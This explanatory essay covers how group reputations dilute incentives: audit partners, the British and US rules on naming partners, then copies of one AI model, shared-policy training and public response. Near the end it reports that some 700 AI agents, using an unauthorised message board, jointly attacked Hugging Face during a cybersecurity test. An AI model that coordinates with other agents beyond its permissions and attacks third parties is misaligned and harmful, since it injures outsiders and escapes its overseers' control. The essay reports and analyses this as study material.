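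If each profession has its own regulator, good work today gives a practitioner one more willing client in the next period, which is worth 9 now. The regulator requires good work only if the outlay is 9 or less, which happens half the time. If two professions of equal size share a regulator and clients expect the same standard from both, good work in both professions gives each practitioner two more willing clients. Together these clients pay 20 and cost 4 to serve, so the gain is worth 14.4 now. The regulator requires good work if the average outlay across the two professions is 14.4 or less, which happens 92 per cent of the time.

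Clients will believe in the common standard only if the regulator has no reason to relax it for one profession. If good work cost 20 in one profession and 8 in the other, the regulator would do better to allow poor work in the first. The professions can therefore share a reputation only if they are not too different. The falling cost of serving extra clients also matters, because it makes good work in one profession more profitable when the other also does good work. If every client cost the same to serve, the regulator would decide on each profession separately, and clients would know that.

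In this model, a larger size helps a profession instead of diluting incentives, because the regulator decides for everyone. If one profession has only a tenth of the practitioners, its clients rarely return. Good work is worth only 1.8 to each of its practitioners, compared with about 13.3 in the larger profession. The small profession would supply good work so rarely that new clients would pay no more than 1, which doesn't cover the cost of serving them. Evans and Guinnane find that a very small profession gains most from joining a large one, though it may have to meet a standard it can't afford.

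The model also gives reason to doubt the common complaint that another group's low standards damage one's own group's name. In nineteenth-century Germany, two groups of credit cooperatives, one mostly urban and the other rural, made this complaint about each other, and continued to do so after a law of 1889 required every cooperative to have an audit every two years. Evans and Guinnane show that if the two groups' costs are unrelated and customers can tell the groups apart, poor work by one has no effect on the other's reputation. If the groups have the same costs, it does have an effect, but need not leave either group worse off. A profession that wants to regulate its neighbours may therefore simply want less competition. Evans and Guinnane cite evidence that practitioners' incomes rose after licensing, which either greater trust or weaker competition could explain.

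Evans and Guinnane's regulator enforces its standard at no cost, but real professional bodies may not. Evans and Guinnane acknowledge that a regulator drawn from the profession may be reluctant to punish a colleague after an abuse. A profession's disciplinary record is therefore hard to interpret, because a body that expels many members may have worse members than another or may be stricter. Chaserant and Harnay describe legal services as credence goods, whose quality clients often cannot judge even after buying them, so a law society that receives few complaints may have careful members or clients who don't notice mistakes. Strict entry rules also complicate comparisons between professions of different sizes, since members who passed a harder examination may do better work whatever the size of their profession.

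Auditing offers a closer test than a comparison of whole professions. Auditors check a company's accounts for its investors. The largest audit firms have many offices under one name. Laws in several countries have changed how easily outsiders can trace an audit to a partner.

### Why a large audit firm has more to lose

An auditor faces a conflict of interest because the managers of the company it audits influence who gets the job. A client can threaten to leave if the auditor will not approve flattering accounts. The threat matters because an auditor who already knows the client's business earns more from the job than it could from a new client. DeAngelo (1981) argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* that a firm with many clients is less likely to give in, because it depends less on any one client and could lose many others if they learned that it had given in.

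DeAngelo's argument concerns the firm, but an individual partner decides whether to give in to a client. Suppose each partner has ten clients, each bringing in $100,000 in profit. One client threatens to leave unless the partner approves misleading accounts. If the partner approves them, there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth comes out and the firm loses half its clients. The table compares the gain from keeping the client with the expected loss, for both the firm and the partner.

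| Partners | Firm: gain / expected loss | Partner, if all share profits equally | Partner, if each keeps the profit from their own clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 / $25,000 | $100,000 / $25,000 | $100,000 / $25,000 |
| 4 | $100,000 / $100,000 | $25,000 / $25,000 | $100,000 / $25,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 / $2,500,000 | $1,000 / $25,000 | $100,000 / $25,000 |

A firm with more than four partners does better by refusing. If the partners share profits equally, each of them also does better by refusing, because sharing reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion. If each partner keeps the profit from their own clients, a partner in a firm of 100 has the same reason to give in as one who works alone, because nearly all of the large firm's much greater loss would fall on the other 99 partners.

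Even with equal shares, a partner may be tempted to give in to a client, because standing up to one can mean extra hours and an unpleasant quarrel, which the partner faces alone. A partner in the firm of 100 would give in if avoiding the extra work and the quarrel was worth more than $24,000 to that partner.

The partner's expected loss stays at $25,000 in the table because one scandal drives away the same fraction of clients at a firm of any size. In the 100/N calculation, outsiders instead judge a group by its average record. If a scandal drove away only five clients regardless of the firm's size, a firm of 100 would have no more to lose than a single practitioner, and each partner's equal share of the expected loss would be $250. DeAngelo's argument is therefore strongest when clients treat one bad audit as evidence about the whole firm, as buyers did in Fishman and colleagues' model when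 careful members never failed.

The case of Arthur Andersen suggests that partners in a large audit firm sometimes have different incentives from the firm as a whole. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its client Enron, although a criminal prosecution contributed to its fall. Choi, Kim and colleagues, in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality and Audit Pricing*, quote figures from the accounting researcher Jere Francis showing that Enron provided less than 2 per cent of Andersen's national revenue from listed clients but more than 35 per cent of the Houston office's. The firm could easily have done without Enron, but its Houston partners had much more reason to keep the client.

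### Large and small offices

Francis and Yu (2009) compared 285 offices of the "Big 4" audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), using 6,568 annual observations of US companies from 2003 to 2005. Larger offices were more likely to issue going-concern reports, which warn that a client may not survive, and their clients managed reported earnings less aggressively. Both results suggest that larger offices do better audits.

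Choi and colleagues reached the same conclusion after controlling for the size of the whole firm and the office's expertise in the client's industry. They also found that larger offices charged more.

These findings are evidence against the simple idea that auditors in bigger groups take less care, but they don't show whether a partner's stake in the firm's name is too small. Every office of a Big 4 firm uses the same name, so a partner in a small office has about as little influence over the firm's reputation as one in a large office. The difference between large and small offices must therefore have another cause. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, a thesis that uses the same sample, proposes that larger offices have more expertise and depend less on any one client. A partner in a large office may also find it easier to consult colleagues and harder to hide a mistake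 from them.

An office may also be large because it was already good, since good offices can attract more clients. For whole audit firms, Francis's early studies suggested that large ones did better work than small ones, but in his inaugural lecture at Maastricht University he says later research has shown that this is true only under certain conditions.

### Requiring partners to sign in Britain

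If dilution weakens partners' incentives, telling outsiders who led each audit should improve the work. Britain made it possible to test this by requiring the lead partner to sign the audit report for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compares British companies before and after the signature requirement, and compares the changes at those companies with changes at companies in the United States and other European countries.

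Audit quality improved after partners began to sign audit reports. According to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, Carcello and Li found a significant fall in abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from unusual accounting judgments rather than cash. Companies also became less likely to only just meet an earnings target, a sign that managers may have adjusted the figures. Compared with a control group, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041. Researchers usually divide accruals by total assets, so this is a fall of about 4 per cent of assets. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because auditors did more work or wanted payment for greater personal risk.

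The results support the dilution argument, but the rule took effect during a financial crisis, which could have made British auditors more cautious even without the rule. Comparing Britain with other countries removes the effect of the crisis only if the crisis affected auditors everywhere in the same way.

### Naming partners in the United States

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), first considered requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names in 2009. Audit firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations and that signing would expose them to lawsuits. After years of argument, the regulator settled for a separate form that names the partner. The firm must file the form within 35 days of the audit report's first appearance in an official filing, and the public can look it up online. The rule applies to reports issued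 from 31 January 2017, and US partners still sign only the firm's name on the report.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, tested the rule's first months. (Chan Li also worked on the British study.) They compared companies whose auditors reported between 31 January and 29 June 2017 with the same companies a year earlier, using data on 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. In this simple comparison, abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts fell, but auditors seemed more likely to give a wrong opinion on a company's internal controls, and fees rose.

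Such changes might have happened without the rule, so Cunningham and colleagues also looked at two groups of companies that it should have affected less:

- Some companies had already identified the audit partner at their annual meeting and put a recording or transcript online. Cunningham and colleagues searched the websites of the 1,500 companies in a leading share index and found 167 that did so in 2016.
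- Other companies received their audit reports between 1 July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just before the rule took effect.

They then asked whether audits changed more at the companies newly subject to the rule than in each comparison group. They found no significant difference on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, these companies became quicker to report bad news relative to good news. Their fees rose by about 4 per cent relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the companies that reported just before the rule. They found no significant effect in a further comparison with British companies either.

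A non-significant result does not rule out a large effect if the estimate is imprecise. For abnormal accruals, the comparison with early disclosers gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The British estimate was more than twice the largest fall in that range. Naming partners may have done some good in the United States, but an immediate effect as large as the British one looks unlikely.

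Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the rule's first year and that auditors finished sooner. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the study compared companies with their own past, without a separate control group. Their own simple comparison also showed some improvements, which mostly disappeared once they added control groups. Cunningham and colleagues' evidence is therefore stronger, although their control groups have weaknesses too. Partners who reported in early January 2017 presumably knew that the next year's form would name them, so some may already have become more careful.

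### Why naming may have made less difference in America

American partners do not sign the report personally. The PCAOB had originally hoped that the act of signing would make partners feel more responsible, and a form filed weeks later may not have that effect. Cunningham and colleagues also note that Britain prohibits class-action lawsuits, so American auditors probably faced a greater threat of being sued even before their names were published. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Blay and colleagues, whom they also cite, found no substantial change when the Netherlands introduced signatures.

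Audit firms can also trace bad work to a partner when the public cannot. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied a period when partners' names were not public in the United States. When a company had to correct its past accounts, the firm often replaced the partner on that company's audit. The partner's other clients also got new partners, though they may not have known of the partner's link to the faulty accounts. This suggests that the firms disciplined partners themselves. That discipline would have given partners a reason to take care even if each had only a tiny effect on the firm's reputation, so publishing their names would have added less incentive.

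Investors also learn little from a partner's name until that partner has a record of several audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared, but a test of a rule's first few months could easily miss a benefit that takes years to develop. In Taiwan, where investors could identify partners, Aobdia and colleagues found that share prices rose when a better partner took over an audit.

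Even when audit partners are named, outsiders may not know why one has left an audit. In April 2017, a scandal broke over KPMG's use of confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) describes how KPMG withheld the names of the partners involved, so investors could not distinguish a partner who had lost their job over the scandal from one who had rotated off the audit as normal. Partners who had done nothing wrong could come under suspicion because they shared the firm's name.

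### What a firm may lose by naming partners

Naming partners can also weaken discipline inside the firm. Basu and Shekhar (2017), in another paper called *What's in a Name?*, model a partner who takes over a client and discovers that the previous partner gave in to pressure. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant and may lead others to shun the new partner. But the new partner still has a reason to report the misconduct if outsiders know only the firm's name, because it damages both partners' reputations. That incentive is weaker when outsiders know who led each audit, since the new partner's own reputation is safe.

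Basu and Shekhar conclude that naming partners improves audits when reporting a colleague has no drawbacks for the person who reports. When the drawbacks are moderate, anonymity may produce better audits. The same problem affects the colleague who reviews an audit before its release and could stop a misleading report from reaching investors. Basu and Shekhar suggest more outside inspection, higher audit fees, or a penalty that the guilty partner pays to the colleague who exposed the misconduct.

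Lee and Levine (2020), in *Audit partner identification and audit quality*, find a similar danger, that a partnership has less reason to spend money on internal quality control when clients can judge partners individually. Whether audits improve overall depends on how strict outside oversight is. Naming partners can also affect how firms assign work and set prices. In a model by Deng, Kim and Ye, partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers.

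The benefits and drawbacks of naming audit partners may both depend on firm size. A sole practitioner is already publicly identified with the firm, so a form that names them should change nothing. Partners in a firm of several hundred should respond most if dilution is the problem. Naming may also weaken discipline less among these partners, because in a firm that large, exposing one colleague might do little for a partner's own reputation even while names are secret. Comparing the effect of naming in small and large firms would therefore test the dilution argument more directly than averaging across all firms.

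## Whether copies of one trained AI model escape the dilution

Copies of an AI model have less room to differ from one another than partners in an audit firm, where one partner can take a risk that all the others would refuse. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and then runs many copies with the same weights. Each copy has its own context, such as the conversation it is having, but all of them follow the same policy, the rule that determines how they behave in a given situation. If further training makes the policy more careful, every copy becomes more careful.

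Copies that share one policy resemble firms bound by a joint decision. In Fishman and colleagues' example, the gain from investing in quality was 0.125 for a lone firm, 0.040 for each of ten firms that decided separately, and 0.522 when one decision bound all ten. Only members who decide separately count toward group size, so a thousand copies with one policy might count as a single member with a very large output. They would then resemble the head office in Nocke and Strausz's model, whose conduct affects every market.

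Copies do not always act alike, though, because their contexts differ and language models usually generate text partly at random. One copy may skip a check that another carries out.

### When copies are only partly alike

Suppose one copy's choice shifts the expected choice of each other copy by a fraction k. If k is 0.3, any other copy is 30 percentage points more likely to behave well when this one does than when it doesn't. In a group of N copies, the effect of one copy's choice on average conduct is

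(1 + (N − 1)k)/N

The 1 represents the copy's own conduct, and each of the other N − 1 copies adds k. With a thousand copies, the effect is 0.001 if k is 0 and about 0.301 if k is 0.3. The effect never falls below k, however large the group is.

The table applies the formula to the apple growers, who share a premium of 100 for a perfect reputation. Good conduct costs 20, so it pays wherever the figure is above 20.

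| Members (N) | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.67 | 25.00 | 41.67 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.90 | 30.70 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 10.09 | 30.07 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 10.00 | 30.00 | 100 |

In a large group, good conduct pays once k reaches about 0.2. Above that level, adding members hardly matters.

The value of k depends on how much is still unknown about the policy, so similar behaviour does not guarantee a high k. Suppose everyone knows that a policy leads to good conduct nine times in ten and that the failures are random. The copies are as alike as they can be, but one copy's failure gives no information about the next copy, so k is 0. Now suppose the policy leads to good conduct either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and nobody knows which. If both are equally likely, one good act raises the expected rate of good conduct among the other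 copies to 82 per cent and one bad act lowers it to 18 per cent, so k is 0.64. Retraining, by contrast, changes the policy itself and so changes the conduct of all the copies.

### Causes and evidence

In this example, the copies' choices are linked because the same training shaped every copy, but one copy's choice does not cause the others' because the copies do not communicate. A copy that counts only what it causes would put its effect on the average at 0.001 and free ride, while one that treats its own choice as evidence about the others' would put the effect at 0.301 and behave well.

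Philosophers disagree about which way of counting is rational. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes two prisoners who may each take a thousand dollars, and who each also receive a million if the other leaves the thousand alone. They get a million each if both leave the thousand, but only a thousand each if both take it. Lewis argued that this is the same problem as Newcomb's, in which a person receives a million only if somebody has predicted that they will leave the thousand. The predictor could build a replica of the person and see what it does, and a fellow prisoner is a rough replica.

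The replica can be very rough. Lewis calculated that leaving the thousand has the higher expected value if the prisoner thinks the two choices will match with an average probability above 0.5005. This corresponds to a k of only 0.001, because the million is worth a thousand times as much as the thousand. The apple growers have much less to gain relative to the cost, so in a large region their choices would have to match about 60 per cent of the time.

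Lewis thought that a rational prisoner takes the money "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because taking it leaves that prisoner a thousand dollars better off whatever the other does. If a thousand copies reasoned this way about a shared reputation, they would all free ride even with k at 1, and all would do worse than if they had behaved well.

Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had underestimated his own argument. Leslie imagines having an exact double in the other half of the universe, who is certain to throw a stone whenever he does. He calls his influence over the double "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for making sure something happens. But his argument needs a double who cannot fail to do the same, and copies of an AI model can act differently when their contexts differ.

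Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reached the opposite conclusion from Lewis without requiring an exact double. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. He argued that, in the same way, reasoning that leads one rational player to cooperate will lead all of them to cooperate. He called players "superrational" if they take this into account and rely on each other to do so. Such players only have to compare everyone cooperating with nobody cooperating.

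Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends, who each chose to cooperate or defect without consulting anyone. Each player's single choice applied to all nineteen others. Each would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. At least two of the six cooperated for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, which is a concern for individual reputation.

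One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others felt the same and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected, because he treated their choices as fixed. Someone who treated their own choice as evidence of what the others would choose might also have defected, because with these payoffs and a cooperation rate of 30 per cent, cooperating has the higher expected value only if k is above about 0.39. Copies of one model could be that closely linked, although twenty people who know the same writer may not be.

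### What the training rewards

Training does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because its updates reach all the copies, but it does have to reward the right thing. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, studied teams whose members all receive the same payoff and may share one policy. They proved that if no small change to the shared policy would improve the payoff, no single member could improve it by acting differently either.

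In one example, two identical self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they go to the same place. The best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Two different policies could earn 2, but neither taxi can raise the average above 1.5 by changing its own policy while the other tosses a coin. Sharing a policy can therefore prevent members from dividing up the work, but it gives no single member a reason to deviate.

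The result depends on the common payoff. An apple grower who decides alone counts only their own share of the benefit to the region. If training rewarded each copy for the group's total profit, it would count the whole benefit, and good conduct would be worthwhile even with k at 0. A copy that reasoned like Lewis would then behave as well as one that reasoned like Hofstadter.

If training instead rewards each copy for its own results, sharing a policy may not help. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to play games against themselves. In one game, two players divided ten coins. In each round, the coins were worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. The players exchanged messages, then each claimed some number of coins. If their claims added up to more than ten, the game divided the coins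 in proportion to the claims.

When training rewarded each player for its own earnings, the model learned to claim everything, and the players split the coins equally and averaged 27.5 per round. When it rewarded them for their total earnings, they gave the coins to whoever valued them more and averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50.

Both players used the same policy in each case, so updating all the copies was not enough to escape the dilution. The training strengthened claims that earned a player more than usual. Claiming more coins earned a player more whatever the partner claimed, so the shared policy became greedier. The training took the partner's claim as given, just as a grower might take the other growers' conduct as given. Rewarding the players' total earnings corrects this because, in a symmetric game, it is equivalent to measuring how one player's earnings would change if both players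 changed together.

Earlier theory had identified a similar problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a result by Bell and colleagues about systems that learn how much each action earns and choose on that basis. When the rewards depend on the policy itself, such a system cannot settle on a policy if an alternative looks better once the system is expected to follow that policy. It therefore cannot settle on cooperating with a copy, because defecting earns more when the partner is sure to cooperate.

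The cooperative players in Piche and colleagues' game were also easy to exploit. Against greedy players, they earned 17.5 per round while their opponents earned 50.6. A third training method taught the model to cooperate with cooperative partners and retaliate against greedy ones, much like a trigger strategy. Players trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy players, although two of the eight training runs still produced greedy players.

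### The developer as owner of the reputation

Unlike a grower who free rides, a copy that takes shortcuts does not keep the money saved, although training may have given it a tendency to take them. The developer receives the higher price that a good reputation brings and loses business when the reputation suffers. It can also change every copy's conduct by retraining the model, provided it notices the misconduct. Its incentive is therefore much like that of a grower who owns the whole region.

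A single firm can still neglect quality if buyers are slow to notice. In the worked example of Winfree and McCluskey's model, a lone firm supplied a quality of 4.88 when its reputation among buyers moved about 63 per cent of the way towards its actual quality in a year, but 4.0 when it moved only about a tenth of the way. The developer may also be slow to notice bad answers, especially if users do not recognise them and so do not complain.

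A developer is also a group of people. A manager who earns a bonus for releasing a model on time may bear little of the loss if the model later misbehaves, just as Arthur Andersen's Houston partners had more reason than the firm as a whole to keep Enron as a client. Other businesses may also affect the reputation. If a thousand companies build products on one model and write their own instructions for it, each can decide whether its copies should mislead customers. Where the public blames the developer, those companies free ride on a reputation they do not own. Showing each company's name to its customers would restore some traceability.

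Dilution can return among developers if the public judges them together. With the apple growers' numbers, six developers of equal size would each lose money by taking care, but a developer with 40 per cent of the market would get back twice what it spent on care.

In Evans and Guinnane's model, poor work by one group need not damage another if customers can tell the groups apart and their costs are unrelated. But AI developers use similar methods, so outsiders might reasonably treat one developer's failure as evidence about the others. Some users also do not know which developer's model a product uses. For both reasons, developers might benefit from a minimum quality standard even if each has complete control over its own copies.

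### Shared choices and shared mistakes

A shared policy links the copies' choices, which strengthens the incentive for good conduct, but it can also link their mistakes, which makes the group's record less informative. In Fishman and colleagues' example, a joint decision by ten firms was worth more than a lone firm's because buyers saw ten separate results. If all ten firms always succeeded or failed together, buyers would learn no more from ten results than from one, and the gain would drop from 0.522 back to 0.125.

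The earlier formula also describes cases in between, where k is now the correlation between two copies' mistakes under a known policy. If this correlation is 0.3, a thousand answers give only as much information about the policy's failure rate as 3.3 independent ones, because 1/0.301 is about 3.3. A million answers would give about the same amount.

Suppose a model has misunderstood one tax rule. An outsider who asks a thousand copies about that rule will get much the same wrong answer each time. Asking varied questions is more useful than asking more copies the same question, because an outsider who asks only about other rules may see a thousand correct answers and never discover the problem.

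Shared mistakes can also make a single failure more informative. A bad apple from one grower reveals little about the other growers in the region. But if a copy gives a wrong answer because of a fault in the policy, any other copy will probably give the same answer in the same situation. The developer can use that failure to find the fault and correct it in every copy.

A reputation for reliability would ideally rest on copies that all choose to be careful but make unrelated mistakes. Copies have the same weights, so they are likely to share their carefulness and their blind spots. Differences in context and random word choice make some of their mistakes independent, but also make it easier for one copy to behave worse than the others.

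### One score for many agents

Rewarding a group for its total result removes the temptation to free ride, but it also makes learning harder because the group's score does not show which members helped. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned a high score, so it may strengthen one member's mistake if another member made up for it.

In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved an upper limit on the noise that the other members of a team can add to one member's training signal. The limit rises in proportion to the number of other members, so it is nine times as high in a team of ten as in a team of two, though the actual noise may be lower. If the team's result is compared with the average result expected from the member's other possible actions, given what the rest did, the limit no longer depends on the size of the team.

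More recently, *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) measured the noise directly in language models. Several agents answered school mathematics problems, another program picked one of the answers, and only that answer received a score. Giving this score to every agent pushed them all in the right direction on average, but each agent's update also reflected the luck of the others.

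The alternative was to reward each agent for its contribution, which is the shared score minus an estimate of what the team would have scored without that agent. Before training, this signal had 41 per cent as much noise as the shared score in teams of three, 15 per cent in teams of six and 9 per cent in teams of nine. In teams of nine, agents trained on their contributions improved more than those trained on the shared score in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, training on contributions made no clear difference.

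Ben-Gal and Tong show that rewarding only the agent whose answer the program picks, which may look like a simpler way to make agents accountable, can reward an agent for displacing its teammates' answers. Suppose two agents both have the correct answer and the program picks the first one 80 per cent of the time. The first agent then receives an average reward of 0.8, although the team would have done just as well without it.

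These agents started from the same model, and in the teams of nine several shared a role, but each had its own small set of additional weights, so they were not exact copies. Kuba and colleagues' theory also gives each agent separate weights. Copies with identical weights should suffer less from the noise, because a single update can combine evidence from all of them. Suppose a thousand copies act independently and receive one score for their average conduct. Each copy's conduct makes up only a thousandth of the score, but the update draws on all thousand choices. By a rough calculation, the score guides training about as well as grading one copy alone would. Grading every copy separately would provide about a thousand times as much information.

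A company's reputation is a single score for millions of interactions and may take months to change, so a developer would learn very little by training directly on it. The developer can learn much more by grading individual answers, since it can usually trace an answer to the copy that gave it even when outsiders cannot. The grades have to reflect what outsiders care about. If graders reward confident answers and customers later discover that the answers were wrong, training will damage the reputation the developer wants to protect.

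The same difficulty arises when a long task receives a single score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that one reward at the end of a task may give only a weak and noisy signal about each of the many decisions that led to it. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring what a single message in a team's conversation was worth. They replace the message, run the rest of the task again, and compare the final scores.

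In a team of two agents, four reruns ranked alternative messages almost as accurately as a reference method that needs much more computation, with a correlation of 0.69. A model trained to predict the score had a correlation of only 0.29. Rerunning requires a complete record of everything the later agents read. A developer can often keep such a record, but a growers' association cannot repeat last year's harvest with one grower's conduct changed.

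### Misconduct in rare situations

A model can behave carefully in ordinary situations and carelessly in unusual ones. Suppose it misbehaves in one interaction in 10,000. If the public judges it by its average conduct, correcting the fault raises that average only from 99.99 to 100 per cent. For a developer whose good name is worth $100 million a year, the improvement is worth $10,000. The developer receives all of that benefit, but the incentive to correct the fault is still diluted, because the reputation is averaged over many situations instead of many members.

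The comparison with the apple growers holds only if the fault takes a lot of work to find and correct. Finding it may take the same work whether it affects one interaction in 100 or one in 10,000. The rarer fault may also not come up in training, since a random batch of 500 interactions has only about a 5 per cent chance of including it. If care instead took the same small effort in every interaction, the developer would have as much reason to take care in rare situations as in common ones.

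The harm can be much larger than the loss of reputation. At a million interactions a day, this model would misbehave about 100 times a day. If each case caused $1,000 of harm, the harm would total $100,000 a day, while the loss of reputation would be worth $10,000 a year. A joint decision does not prevent this harm, because every copy has the same fault.

However, outsiders may judge an AI model by its worst incident rather than its average, as in DeAngelo's argument, which assumes that one bad audit drives away half of a firm's clients. In Fishman and colleagues' model, a single failure destroyed a group's reputation, but only if members were alike in ability and careful members never failed. Copies of one AI model meet the first condition better than wine growers do, but they do not meet the second, because even a well-trained model makes mistakes.

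The next table shows how likely a model is to have at least one serious incident in a million interactions, if incidents are independent.

| Rate of serious incidents | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |

If a single incident ruins the model's reputation, reducing the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents 90 incidents over a million uses but does almost nothing for the reputation. The next tenfold reduction helps considerably, and the one after that helps even more. So when outsiders judge the model by its worst incident, only developers who can bring the rate close to zero have a strong incentive to do so. Other developers would have a reason to improve if outsiders also considered the number and severity of incidents.

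Shared mistakes change these figures. Suppose incidents still average 1 in 100,000 interactions but always come in groups of a thousand, because one unusual situation affects many copies at once. The chance of any incident in a million interactions is then only about 1 per cent, so outsiders would usually see a perfect record. The first failure they saw would involve a thousand copies.

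## What has been observed of AI copies and of the public's response to them

Copies of one AI model count as a single member of a group only if they behave alike, and their developer has a strong reason to keep them careful only if the public holds their failures against the developer. Evidence on how alike models are comes from games, exam questions and one large incident. The public's response has been studied mainly through experiments in which people read about a failure and then judged other AI systems.

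### Telling a model that it faces itself

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether telling a language model that it was playing against itself changed how much it gave in a public goods game. The game lasted 20 rounds, and each player received 10 points per round. The common pool grew by 60 per cent before the players split it equally, so with two players each point given returned 0.80 points to the giver.

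The first two experiments paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. The instructions told each model either that its opponent was another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing against itself. They also told some models to pursue the common good and others to maximise their own points. The table shows how many more points per round a model gave, on average, when told it was playing against itself, in games where both players had the same goal.

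| Model | Common good, first experiment | Common good, second experiment | Own points, first experiment | Own points, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, models pursuing the common good gave less when told they faced themselves, and models pursuing their own points gave more. Long and Teplica suspect this is related to the models' knowledge of their own abilities, but the models rarely mentioned their abilities in their written reasoning.

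The second experiment used reworded instructions, did not ask for reasoning and did not repeat the opponent's name every round. Seven of the eight averages in the table shrank by more than two thirds, and some changed direction, though Long and Teplica describe the effects as slightly weaker. Repeating the name every round may have caused part of the original effect. Sonnet 4's output in one game included a complaint about a "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent.

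Only the third experiment used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under identical instructions. Each point given now returned 0.40 to the giver, as in Wu and colleagues' groups of four people. When told that they were playing against themselves, copies of Sonnet 4 pursuing the common good gave up to 2.5 points more per round, and copies of Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Copies of Qwen3 pursuing their own points also gave up to 2.5 more, but copies of Llama 4 with that goal stopped giving sooner. GPT-4o's behavior did not change significantly. Long and Teplica count seven of the twelve results as statistically significant.

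The four players were copies in every game of this experiment, whether or not their instructions said so. The comparison therefore shows the effect of telling them, not how closely their choices were linked. By the formula in the previous section, a player who treats its own choice as evidence of the others' should give everything if k is above 0.25 in a pair or 0.5 in a group of four. A player who reasons as Lewis did should ignore the information. The models did neither consistently. The repeated rounds make their reasons harder to identify, because a player might also give to encourage later contributions. A single round with no feedback would be a cleaner test.

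Sharing weights did not prevent free riding. With no goal in their instructions, the four copies of Llama 4 ended up giving almost nothing, whether or not they knew they were copies. Copies of Qwen3 instructed to pursue the common good settled at giving about 8 points out of 10. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore decide for every copy that receives them, but without such a decision the copies may not cooperate. The free riding fits Piche and colleagues' result that a shared policy can still learn to be greedy.

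Training also affects whether models cooperate. Long and Teplica cite work by Piedrahita and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often free rode in a public goods game, while other models mostly cooperated.

Outside an experiment, a copy may have to work out for itself that it is dealing with another copy. Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models, but Davidson and colleagues found that models did not consistently pick out their own earlier answers to questions. Long and Teplica's results also may not hold for current models, because all four models in their games date from 2025 or earlier.

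### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

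That is 58 per cent, but the share depends on which agents one counts. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were active during it. Over 90 per cent of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that attacked were less than 4 per cent of the total. Most of the others never used the board and may not have known about the attack.

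Agents with the same opportunity acted in strongly related but not uniform ways. This does not measure the correlation that comes from shared weights, because the agents came from several models and could read each other's messages. Some may have joined because others did, as people do.

The count does illustrate the earlier point about incidents that happen in groups. Most of the misconduct against Hugging Face took place within a few days, in a single incident that the public would presumably judge as one failure.

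### Different models that make the same mistakes

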